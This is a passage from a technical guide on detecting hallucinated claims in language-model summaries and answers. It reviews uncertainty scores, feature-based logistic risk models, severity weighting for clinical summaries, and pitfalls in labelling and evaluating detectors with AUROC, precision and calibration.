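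Contradiction was a much weaker signal for an invented award. The biography credited Byrne with a President's Award of Excellence in Architecture, while the fresh answers named the Royal Gold Medal twice and the RIAI Gold Medal once. A person can win several awards, so the model rated the contradiction at only 20% to 40%. Semantic entropy would treat the awards as three different answers, split 2, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 1.04 nats. It would flag the invented award, but it would also flag a true one if the architect had won all three.

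IUQ also carries doubt from each claim to later ones, with less weight the further apart they are, because a false premise tends to affect the claims that follow. It multiplies the accumulated doubt by the support share. As printed, the formula gives higher uncertainty to claims with more support, so its direction needs checking here too.

On biographies, IUQ's AUROC averaged 0.864 over six models, compared with 0.833 for the support share alone and 0.841 for closeness centrality, a graph score that is higher when fewer links separate a claim from the rest of the graph. On other topics, IUQ averaged 0.740, the support share 0.723 and closeness centrality 0.714. With GPT-4o, IUQ's questions did not improve on closeness centrality for biographies (0.748 against 0.749).

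Most of the gain comes from the questions rather than from passing doubt to later claims. In a comparison of four models on biographies, the support share averaged about 0.825 with neither step, 0.849 with the questions, and 0.856 with both.

### Finding the wrong words

Scoring a text claim by claim may still not show a reader which word is wrong. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) checked 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 in shorter units, such as "December 18, 1949", which they call entities. Of the 18,785 entities, 15% were wrong.

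Yeh and colleagues then computed five uncertainty scores from the token probabilities of 17 other models. The scores therefore measure how improbable the text was under a model that had not written it. The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model, and larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones.

For Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the study, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), reports an AUROC of 0.57 for three of the scores, including plain token probability and entropy. The best score, Focus, reached 0.78. It uses only keywords, such as names and numbers, and carries over uncertainty from earlier words.

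Even Focus raised many false alarms. At its best threshold, it found 66% of the wrong entities, and 38% of its flags were correct. If 15 of 100 entities were wrong, Focus would flag about 26 and find 10 of the errors, while token entropy would flag about 76 and find 13.

Many false alarms were correct names. One biography listed three films the actress Taral Hicks had appeared in. The films could have come in any order, so each title had a low probability where it appeared. This is the same problem as with optional detail, but at the level of tokens.

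Plain token probability also made the models look least certain at the start of a sentence, even though only 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six.

Yeh and colleagues could not test semantic entropy because it gives no score for individual words. Asking separate questions about each detail can partly fill this gap. If the answers about a birthplace agree but those about the birth year do not, the year is suspect. It therefore helps to keep the score for each question as well as the average.

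### How claims and questions go wrong

Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how GPT-4 had split all 21 biographies into claims, but extraction can fail on harder texts. A sentence such as "She resigned the following year" can't be understood on its own, so the extraction prompt for SeSE includes an instruction to replace pronouns with names. Claims also need to keep their times and conditions, because "Profits doubled" may be true of one year and false of the next.

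A claim can also contain more than one fact. *IUQ* gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a model may return as a single claim. If only one of six questions is about the wrong part, and its answers all differ while the answers to each of the other questions agree, the average score is 1.39 / 6 ≈ 0.23. That is lower than if every question had one answer that differed from the rest. Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the error, but then one badly written question could flag a correct claim.

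Farquhar and colleagues found that the main source of error was writing the questions, which sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. A question can also give away its answer. "Which patent office in Bern employed Einstein?" will produce agreement whether or not the model knows where he worked. A false premise can have the same effect, as in "What kind of buildings did Rory Byrne's firm design?" if no such firm exists.

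The text before the claim can also give away the answer. Including it helps identify the person or event a question is about, but if it already calls Byrne an architect, the fresh answers may repeat the mistake. IUQ therefore leaves it out, so its questions have to make sense on their own.

Some questions have several right answers. Zhao, Peng and colleagues asked two small Llama models where Einstein was born. One answered "Ulm, Germany" five times, "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" three times and "Germany" twice. The other split its answers in the same proportions among Ulm, Bern and Vienna. With strict grouping, both sets score 1.03 nats, although only the second contains errors. The looser rule can group the first model's three answers together, because "Ulm, Germany" entails the other two.

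The looser rule does not help with lists. When Llama 3.1 8B named the organs that lupus affects most, all ten samples included the skin and kidneys, but the other organs differed. Most of these lists do not entail one another, so the disagreement score is high even though the model's main answer was marked correct. Asking "Does lupus commonly affect the kidneys?" would avoid the problem, but a yes-or-no question reveals the claim to the model. Any choice that reduces false alarms also misses more errors.

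The procedure cannot detect omissions, because it scores only the claims a text makes. If a summary reports that a drug lowered blood pressure but not that the trial stopped early because of side effects, every claim in it can be correct and score 0. Extracting claims from the other samples and checking whether the summary covers them could catch some omissions, but not those that all the samples share. The procedure also misses errors that the model repeats in every fresh answer.

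### Keep the source in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues suggested adapting the method to summarization but did not test it there. The main change is that the prompt must include the source when the model answers the questions. The answers then show whether the model interprets the source consistently, rather than what it learned about the world in training.

Removing the source causes both false alarms and misses. Suppose an article reports a company's profit for the last quarter and the summary copies the figure correctly. Without the article, the model can only guess the figure, so its answers will vary and the detector will flag a faithful claim. If the summary instead adds a well-known fact that isn't in the article, the model will answer consistently from memory, and the unfaithful claim will score 0.

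The opposite happens with the article that has a misprinted year. With the source in the prompt, the model will probably answer 2001 every time, which matches the summary, so the factual error goes undetected. Without the source, the model may answer 2010. Builders who care about both kinds of fault can ask the questions with and without the source, but they should keep the two scores separate.

The prompt should also let the model answer that the source doesn't give the information. If all five fresh answers say this but the summary makes a claim, ordinary entropy is only 0.45, because five of the six texts agree. The rule for refusals handles this case better, because it gives such a question the highest possible score.

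### Counting the calls

Suppose a summary has 20 claims, with three questions per claim and five answers per question. Extracting the claims takes one call, writing the questions takes 20, and answering them takes 20 × 3 × 5 = 300, for a total of 321 calls. Each of the 60 questions has six texts to group. Grouping them takes 10 entailment verdicts per question if they all agree and 30 if they all differ. The total is between 600 and 1,800 verdicts, which a small entailment model can handle with little compute.

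With six questions per claim and three answers per question, as in the biography experiment, the same summary would need 401 calls, including 360 for the answers. SeSE would need 211 calls for 10 samples, one extraction and 200 support checks. The support checks are independent, so they can run at the same time, as can the answers to the questions.

For summaries, the length of the source matters more than the number of calls. Sending a 2,000-token source with each of 300 answer requests means processing 600,000 tokens. If the provider can return five samples per prompt, 60 requests are enough and the total falls to 120,000.

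*IUQ* reports that its method uses 47% more tokens than a graph method, but that comparison includes the tokens used to check the claims against Wikipedia, which was done only for the experiment. Without that stage, the method's questions, answers and contradiction checks add about 81% more tokens.

A builder can save calls by first comparing the claims with a few sampled summaries, then asking questions only about the claims that most samples omit. If that leaves 8 of the 20 claims, the number of answers falls from 300 to 120. These are the claims most at risk of being wrongly flagged because the samples left out an optional detail. But the builder then never asks about errors that most samples share, such as Byrne's career as an architect.

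## How to combine uncertainty with other features to estimate the risk of errors in a summary

Disagreement between a model's samples can be a poor guide to errors when the source text is in the prompt, as it is when the model writes a summary. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets with three small, older models. Only one dataset, RAGTruth, comes with source texts. It contains summaries, answers based on a passage and descriptions written from structured data.

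Human annotators had marked every stretch of text that the source contradicts or does not support. Agnimo and colleagues counted an output as wrong if it had at least one mark, so the target is unfaithful statements. By this standard, 57% to 67% of each model's 1,959 outputs were wrong. These are the AUROCs of four scores:

| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
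| Token uncertainty (−ln p), added up | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Token uncertainty (−ln p), averaged | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Number of tokens in the output | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance with all three models, so outputs with errors tended to have less disagreement than outputs without them. On short factual questions with no source, the same score averaged 0.68.

The way the score weights long outputs may be part of the explanation. This version uses each sample's raw probability, without averaging over tokens. If one of ten outputs is 20,000 times as probable as each of the others, it gets nearly all the weight and the entropy is close to 0, even if no two outputs agree. But U_EigV, which doesn't use token probabilities, reached only 0.29 on Mistral 7B, so the weighting can't be the full explanation.

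Pooling the three tasks may also affect the figures. If the outputs for one task often contain errors but vary little, disagreement will look like a sign of accuracy in the pooled data. Agnimo and colleagues don't report separate results for summaries, so the figures may not describe summaries well.

### Why length looks like a good detector

With Llama 2 13B, token count predicted errors better than any of the uncertainty scores. The share of wrong outputs rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of outputs to 85% in the longest. Within groups of outputs of similar length, however, token count was close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

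A longer output has more chances to contain an error. If every claim has a 2% risk and the errors are independent, an output with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an output with 40 claims has a 55% chance. Length can therefore help predict whether an output contains an error even when claims in long outputs are no riskier than those in short ones, but it can't show a reader which claim to check.

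Summed token uncertainty also rises with length. The average did much worse than the sum with all three models. Within length groups, the sum still reached 0.64 to 0.75 with Mistral 7B, so it contained information beyond length, but it fell to chance or below with the Llama models.

The best score also depends on the task. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the dataset, the rankings of the scores had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. So a score's success on trivia questions gives little reason to expect it to work on summaries.

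### What other features can add

Checking a summary against its source gives a detector information that samples alone do not contain. The table lists features the detector could use.

| Feature | What it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the source | Claims that the source contradicts or never makes | Claims that combine distant parts of the source |
| Names and numbers absent from the source | Invented people, places, dates and amounts | Correct rounding, and real names attached to the wrong facts |
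| Length of the summary and position of the claim | Summaries with many chances for error, and riskier late details | Telling apart neighbouring claims |
| Compression (source length divided by summary length) | Summaries that merge many facts into few sentences | Summaries that shorten a text by copying a few sentences |
| Token probabilities | Words the model found improbable given the source | Rare but correct names |
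| Internal states | Some errors that the model repeats in every sample | Closed models |
| A second model's judgement | Wrong relations between people, events and causes | True additions, and mistakes that both models make |

To measure entailment, a builder can split the source into passages, estimate the probability that each passage entails the claim and take the highest value. Keeping one value per claim is better than averaging the values over the summary, because an average can hide a low score. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.86.

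Checking whether each name and number in a summary appears in the source takes less compute than running an entailment model, and it catches different errors. Suppose a source says that Alpha's profit rose to $3 million and Beta's fell to $2 million. The check would catch a summary that gives Alpha's profit as $4 million, but not one that says Alpha's profit fell to $2 million, because every name and number in that summary appears in the source. An entailment model might catch this second error.

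Agnimo and colleagues also tested AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. It averaged 0.71 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.69 for output length and 0.42 for semantic entropy. They don't say which text AlignScore used as the reference in that test, though the source is the natural choice. If it was the source, checking whether the source supports the summary is a better starting point than semantic entropy, but still far from reliable.

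A model's hidden states seem to help detect errors only when a method learns from labelled examples. Measures of how unusual the hidden states are, fitted without labelled errors, performed among the worst on RAGTruth, with Mahalanobis distance averaging 0.27. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that an output with an error need not look unusual, since it comes from the same model as the correct outputs. The probes described earlier avoid this problem because they learn from labelled answers.

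Asking a second model to check the summary has a different weakness. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,336 news summaries in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They left about a third correct, added a true fact from outside the source to another third, and a false claim to the rest. For example, one summary mentioned a hospital in Belfast, and the added text called Belfast either "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America".

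The judge models had to sort the summaries into these three groups. GPT-4o reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Letting it retrieve evidence from the source and then from a knowledge base raised its score to 0.50. True additions were the hardest to classify, because the judges' own knowledge influenced their verdicts. Current models may do better, but the prompt should still have the judge assess separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

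### Fitting a logistic model

Logistic regression is a simple way to turn several features into one estimate of risk. It multiplies each feature x by a weight b, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The model's builder collects summaries, splits them into claims and has people label each claim. The builder then fits the model by choosing the weights that minimize cross-entropy loss on those labels. Anyone who wants to detect both unfaithful statements and factual errors should label them separately and fit a model for each.

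This invented example uses three features. Lack of entailment is 1 minus the highest entailment probability and has a weight of 4. A missing name or number counts as 1 and has a weight of 1.5. Semantic entropy, computed from answers to questions about the claim with the source in the prompt, has a weight of 0.8. The constant b₀ is −5.

| Invented claim | Lack of entailment | Missing name or number | Semantic entropy | Estimated risk |
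|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | No | 0 | 0.8% |
| B | 0.05 | No | 1.03 | 1.8% |
| C | 0.70 | Yes | 0 | 33% |
| D | 0.70 | Yes | 1.03 | 53% |

An entropy of 1.03 multiplies the odds of an error by exp(0.8 × 1.03) ≈ 2.3 whatever the other features are. This adds one percentage point of risk for a claim that the source clearly supports and 20 points for a claim with little support. The model can therefore assign a low risk to a well-supported claim even when the samples disagree about it, which a threshold on uncertainty alone can't do.

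The fitted weights are worth checking before anyone uses the model. A model fitted to data like RAGTruth could give semantic entropy a negative weight, so that more disagreement would lower the estimated risk. That might improve results on similar data but worsen them on other data.

Labelled data usually contains few errors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per feature, so a model with three features needs about 30. If 2% of claims are wrong, finding that many takes around 1,500 labelled claims. Builders can save work by labelling more of the suspicious claims, but they then have to correct the model's constant, b₀. If 20% of the training claims are wrong but only 2% are wrong in use, the odds of an error fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, so b₀ has to fall by about 2.5. This correction assumes that the builder chose the extra errors without regard to their features. Otherwise,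 each claim needs a weight that reflects its chance of selection.

### Checking what uncertainty adds

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see how much difference it makes. Here, the builder fits the model with and without the uncertainty features and compares the two versions on new source documents. All claims about one document must go in the same set, either training or test, or the model may do well just because it was trained on similar claims.

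Suppose uncertainty alone has an AUROC of 0.65, the source checks and length together have 0.80, and all the features together have 0.81. Uncertainty contains information about errors, but the other features already supply most of it. The builder would have to decide whether raising the AUROC by 0.01 is worth hundreds of model calls per summary.

A large weight doesn't prove that a feature improves the model, because weight can shift between correlated features without changing the predictions much. Three of the best scores in the study by Agnimo and colleagues had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with one another, although their formulas look quite different. Adding all three to a model would probably help little more than adding one.

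The gain could also be due to chance. To check, the builder can redraw the test documents at random, with replacement, 1,000 times and compute the difference in performance between the two models each time. If the difference is often zero or negative, the test has not shown that uncertainty helps.

### BEACON and the danger of pooled data

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from combining features. Its system computes 31 features from about 30 outputs per question. These include semantic entropy, the spread of the answers' embeddings, token probabilities, and whether the answer changes when the model reasons first or is given a rephrased question. A classifier made of many small decision trees then uses the features to estimate the risk of error. When Mistral 7B answered questions from seven datasets, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with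 0.60 for semantic entropy alone.

Most of that gain may come from recognising which dataset a question comes from. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% on a set of yes-or-no questions to 85% on a set that requires several steps of reasoning. A detector that ignored the answers and scored each question by its dataset's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.78, based on the dataset sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list.

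Their results within single datasets also support this. When they trained and tested the classifier on one dataset at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, below the pooled figure on all seven datasets. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop.

Each feature was rescaled separately for each dataset, which could have let the classifier identify the dataset a question came from. With five samples, discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, and after rescaling, an entropy of 0 becomes a different number in each dataset. Decision trees can easily pick out such numbers. This rescaling also requires knowing which dataset a question belongs to, and that information may not be available when a detector is in use.

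The comparison with semantic entropy is uneven too, since Bera and colleagues trained a classifier on their own features but used the raw entropy score. They labelled an answer as wrong if its embedding was not similar enough to that of a reference answer, which can mislabel correct answers that include extra detail. The dataset sizes they list add up to 6,017, but they give the total as 7,617.

A smaller version with four features and five calls reached 0.78, against 0.79 for all 31 features in the same comparison, so the full set may not be essential. If a summary detector's training data mixed error-prone medical summaries with safer news summaries, the detector might learn to recognise medical language and give much the same risk to every medical summary. Measuring the AUROC within each type of document would reveal this.

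### Averages, tuned weights and products

In *Metric Ensembles for Hallucination Detection*, Forbes, Katlana and Ortiz (2023) averaged 13 measures, including word overlap, entailment, SelfCheckGPT and ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used the biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study and treated the matching Wikipedia text as the source, although GPT-3 had written the biographies from memory.

The weighted average had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, which was better than SelfCheckGPT alone (0.60) but worse than GPT-4 alone (0.89). Forbes and colleagues set the weights by hand, giving each family of measures roughly equal influence.

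Averaging works best when the measures are about equally accurate and make unrelated errors. If two measures have unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, their plain average has an error variance of (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the better measure alone. Giving the better measure a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 lowers the variance to 0.8. Averaging also helps less when the errors are related. When Forbes and colleagues averaged GPT-4's ratings at seven temperatures, the correlation rose only from 0.895 for the best single temperature to 0.901, because the ratings were nearly the same.

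*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that computes a weighted average of sampling scores, token-probability scores and judgements by language models. To tune the weights, the user supplies prompts with ideal answers. The package grades the model's answers against these and searches for the weights that give the best AUROC or another chosen measure. This grading suits summaries poorly, because a faithful summary may select different facts from the ideal answer. Unless the user supplies a grader, the model that wrote the answers also grades them. The package outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, but after tuning for AUROC, a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 10% risk of error.

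*CoCoA* multiplies two scores instead of averaging them. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, define it as

U = U_info × (1/M) Σ (1 − gᵢ)

where U_info is a token-probability score for the output that the user will read, M is the number of samples and gᵢ is the similarity between that output and sample i. If U_info is 20 and the average similarity is 0.7, the score is 20 × 0.3 = 6. If every sample has the same meaning as the output, the similarity is 1 and the score is 0, however improbable the output's tokens were. Agreement can therefore cancel a warning from the token probabilities, which is a drawback when the model repeats an error.

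Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on short news summaries by three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed up to half of the outputs, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. The *prediction rejection ratio* is 1 if this improves quality as much as removing the worst outputs first would, and 0 if it does no better than removing outputs at random.

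| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Token uncertainty, added up | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| CoCoA | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With Llama and Mistral, most of CoCoA's advantage over semantic entropy comes from the token probabilities. Comparing the samples adds a further 0.04 to 0.06 with all three models. This is decent evidence that disagreement contributes something on summaries, but AlignScore judged the quality, not people. AlignScore needs only the summary and the article, which a detector already has, so a builder who trusted AlignScore could use it directly instead of using uncertainty to predict its result.

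The gain did not carry over to the human labels in RAGTruth, where Agnimo and colleagues found that CoCoA had a lower AUROC than its own token-probability component with each of the three models. CoCoA averaged 0.62 and the component averaged 0.64. On short factual questions CoCoA was ahead, with 0.73 against 0.71. The samples seem to help more on questions with one answer than on tasks where the model chooses what to include. Asking questions about individual claims might work better than comparing whole outputs, but none of these studies tested that on summaries.

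### From the risk of a claim to the risk of a summary

A claim-level model gives each claim a risk pᵢ. If errors are independent, the probability that a summary contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a summary has 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. At 2% per claim, the chance of at least one error is 33%. So even if a model ranks claims well, its risk estimate for a whole summary can be far off when its probabilities for individual claims are slightly off.

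Errors often cluster, as earlier sections described, so they fall in fewer summaries than independent errors would. In the extreme case, the 20 claims are either all right or all wrong, and the risk for the summary is 1%. In a milder case, the risk per claim is 0.5% in 90% of summaries and 5.5% in the other 10%. The average is still 1%, but about 15% of the summaries contain an error.

However errors in different claims depend on each other, P is at least the highest claim risk and at most the sum of the risks, so for the 20 claims it lies between 1% and 20%. The expected number of errors always equals the sum, here 0.2. To estimate P better, a builder can fit a second logistic model on whole summaries, with the result of the formula as one feature. The formula already accounts for length through the number of claims, so an extra weight for length in the second model should be kept only if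 an ablation shows that it improves the estimate.

### Weighting errors by severity

A misspelt street name and a wrong drug dose count equally in the probability that a summary contains any error. In their human ratings, Forbes and colleagues counted a minor inaccuracy half as much as a major one. In a medical setting, the difference in severity between harmless and dangerous errors is much larger.

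Suppose a model summarizes a hospital stay for the patient's family doctor. The risks and severity weights in this example are invented.

| Claim | Risk | Severity if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient arrived by ambulance | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| The follow-up appointment is in six weeks | 2% | 10 | 0.20 |
| The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, every day | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |

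Expected harm is the risk multiplied by the severity. The ambulance claim is the most likely to be wrong, but it contributes only 4% of the total expected harm of 1.25. A clinician with time to check one claim should check the dose.

Clinicians have to choose the weights, because the samples and token probabilities don't show how an error would affect a patient. The amount of wrong text doesn't show this either. In RAGTruth, 1,207 of Llama 2 7B's outputs contained an unfaithful statement, but such statements made up at least 10% of the tokens in only 516 of them. A 10% cutoff would miss a summary whose only error was a wrong dose, which may be a single token.

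It is better to keep severity out of the logistic model and multiply the predicted probability by it afterwards. Giving severe errors extra weight during fitting means the output is no longer a plain probability, and changing a severity weight then requires refitting the model.

The expected harms of individual claims can be added even when their errors are not independent. But the total doesn't show whether the risk comes from one serious claim or many trivial ones. Twenty claims like the one about the ambulance have a combined expected harm of 1.00, the same as the single claim about the warfarin dose. A clinical system should therefore also report the probability of at least one serious error. If a summary has three serious claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, that probability is about 3%.

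The labels for a clinical detector should count an unsupported diagnosis as an error even if it sounds likely. For example, if a record lists metformin, a model may write that the patient has diabetes, since that is the drug's main use. But doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so the statement may be false. A judge model that relies on its own medical knowledge may still mark the diagnosis as correct.

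Claim scores also miss omissions. To catch them, a builder can list the items that every summary must cover, such as allergies, current medicines and pending test results, and look for them in the record. The builder can then assign a separate severity weight to each item that is in the record but missing from the summary.

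## How to test a detector and choose its threshold

Testing a detector requires outputs that someone has already labelled as right or wrong. The labels determine which flags count as hits and which as false alarms, so labelling mistakes distort the results.

### Who decides what counts as an error

People agree closely about errors in short answers. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers by 17 models against verified reference answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

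Summaries are harder to judge. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked suspicious passages in 750 summaries by ten models. When the only options were "faithful" and "clearly and unacceptably unfaithful", agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale. It fell to 0.68 with a category for harmless additions and to 0.58 with one for questionable cases. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

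The choice of categories also affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third out of ten models when only unacceptable statements counted as errors, but came seventh when questionable and harmless statements counted too.

Labels also depend on what evidence annotators may use. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores recovered when checkers could use outside knowledge, because the human writers had added true background that was not in the source. This is another reason to label unfaithful statements and factual errors separately.

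Labels should also match the unit that the detector scores. Bao and colleagues give each summary the worst label of any passage in it, so a single bad claim makes the whole summary faulty. If every summary had one bad claim out of 20, 5% of the claims and 100% of the summaries would be faulty. Results for claims therefore can't be compared with results for summaries.

### When labels and scores share a bias

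Large tests usually rely on automatic labels. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how these labels can favour some detectors over others.

A common way to label answers as correct or wrong is to count the words they share with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", a correct answer in a full sentence gets a low score and may be labeled wrong. Some uncertainty scores, such as the sum of −ln p over an answer's tokens, also rise with length. A detector that uses one of these scores may then flag a long correct answer, and the test will count it as a detected error.

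Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5. If the automatic labels mark half of the long right answers as wrong, the same detector's AUROC rises to 0.65.

Santilli and colleagues prove that any bias shared by the labels and the score distorts AUROC in this way, whether or not it involves length. Labelling errors unrelated to the score only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5.

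They then tested eight uncertainty scores on four question-answering datasets with four models, changing only how they labelled the answers. The seven labelling methods included word overlap, embedding similarity and judge models. The ranking of the scores changed with the labelling method. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive under word overlap and embedding similarity, but came last under the judge models.

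Four people rated each of 450 answers to help determine which labels to trust. The judge models, including AlignScore, agreed best with the human ratings. A version of word overlap that checks only how much of the reference appears in the answer, and so doesn't penalize extra words, came second. Most of the other methods based on word overlap or embeddings agreed poorly with people, partly because their results depended heavily on the cut-off between right and wrong.

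The experiments covered only question answering, and a judge that works there may not work on summaries. Using the same model to group the samples and label the answers can also bias the uncertainty scores and the labels in the same way. If the model mistakes a correct paraphrase for a different answer, it may both raise the uncertainty score and label the paraphrase as wrong. Builders should use different models for the two jobs and check the labelling model against human labels on their own summaries.

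### How the choice of labels can change the winner

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing the labels that favor it most. A score based on an answer's least probable token ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases when labels were averaged over several judge models, and in 50% when labels were chosen to favor it. The share rose from 56% to 67% for length-normalized semantic entropy and from 31% to 56% for answer length alone.

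They also give a formula for random labelling errors. If each label has a probability p of being wrong,

AUROC with noisy labels = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of outputs are mislabelled, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 will measure 0.74 when right and wrong outputs are equally common. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the same rate of labelling errors lowers the measured AUROC to about 0.59, because roughly two thirds of the outputs labelled wrong are actually right. Summaries usually contain few errors, so a good detector can look weak on them even when the judge that labels them is fairly accurate.

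Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different models and prompts, and averaging the AUROCs computed from each. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. A lead of 0.02 under a single judge is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share, so the test still needs some human labels.

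The problem also affects summaries. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 uncertainty scores using 31 automatic measures of summary quality. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and an older model, BART, wrote the summaries. The ranking of the scores depended on the quality measure, even among measures of the same property.

UniEval's consistency score and SummaC both assess whether a summary agrees with its source, but they can give conflicting results for the same uncertainty score. When Llama 2 summarized emails, the probability of the whole summary had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.14 under UniEval, which is better than random, and −0.13 under SummaC, which is worse than random. On 100 dialogue summaries with human labels, the uncertainty scores were little or no better than a random order.

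He et al. recommend testing with several unrelated quality measures. This advice is too broad for an error detector, because many of the 31 measures assess fluency, coherence or relevance, and a detector should not get credit for finding clumsy sentences. It is better to choose one kind of error and label it well.

### From AUROC to flags

Even with perfect labels, an AUROC does not show how many flags a detector will raise or how many of them will be right. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* that most studies still use measures that involve no threshold.

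Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and a detector flags 70% of them and 20% of the rest. It raises 35 correct flags and 190 false alarms. Its *recall*, the share of faulty summaries it flags, is 70%, but its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 16% (35 of 225).

These rates are not unusually bad for a detector. They correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83 if the scores of faulty and correct summaries follow bell curves of equal width. Accuracy would be misleading here, because this detector classifies 79.5% of the summaries correctly, while one that flagged nothing would classify 95% correctly.

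This example assumes a 5% error rate, and precision depends heavily on that rate. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates for models released up to mid-2025, measured by a judge model given examples labelled by people. The table applies the same detector at several of these rates.

| Share of faulty outputs | Flags per 1,000 | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 205 | 7 | 3% |
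| 5% (assumed) | 225 | 35 | 16% |
| 6.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 231 | 44 | 19% |
| 15.9% (GPT-4o) | 279 | 111 | 40% |
| 20.7% (Qwen2.5 72B) | 304 | 145 | 48% |

These rates may not be for summaries alone, because the leaderboard described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also covers question answering and text written from structured data. The models are no longer the best available.

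Liu and colleagues compared summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human-written ones. The models' summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower on average on four automatic measures of factual accuracy. The models evidently still made errors, but these gaps between average scores do not show what share of summaries was faulty. Builders therefore have to measure that rate for their own model and documents. If people find 20 faulty summaries in a random sample of 400, the rate is 5%, give or take about two percentage points.

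A detector with high precision can also miss most hallucinations. In Wizwand's table of benchmark results, *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, SelfCheckGPT has 84% precision but only 14% recall, while RT4CHART has nearly the same precision and 72% recall.

A *precision–recall curve* plots precision against recall at every threshold. Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the error rate, so if 5% of summaries are faulty, a useful detector's curve lies above 5%. Unlike an AUROC, the curve changes with the error rate, so the test set should have the error rate expected in use.

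### What remains after rejection

A *rejection curve* shows how the quality of the remaining outputs improves as the detector removes more of the most uncertain ones. Removing the 225 flagged summaries in the example leaves 775, of which 15 are faulty, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.9%. Removing 225 at random would leave it at about 5%.

The prediction rejection ratio from the previous section summarizes the curve in one number. Vashurin and colleagues stopped the curve after removing half of the outputs, while He and colleagues used the full range, so their ratios are not directly comparable.

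One point on the curve is often more useful to a builder than the ratio. If reviewers can read 10% of the summaries, the builder needs to know how many errors remain after they read the riskiest 10%. Anyone reporting the curve should also count what the filter removes, which in the example includes 190 good summaries.

### Checking the predicted risks

The combined model from the previous section outputs a risk for each summary. To check whether these risks are calibrated, the builder sorts the test summaries into bins by predicted risk and compares each bin's average prediction with its share of faulty summaries. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps:

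ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share faulty in bin b − average predicted risk in bin b|

where n_b is the number of summaries in the bin and N is the total.

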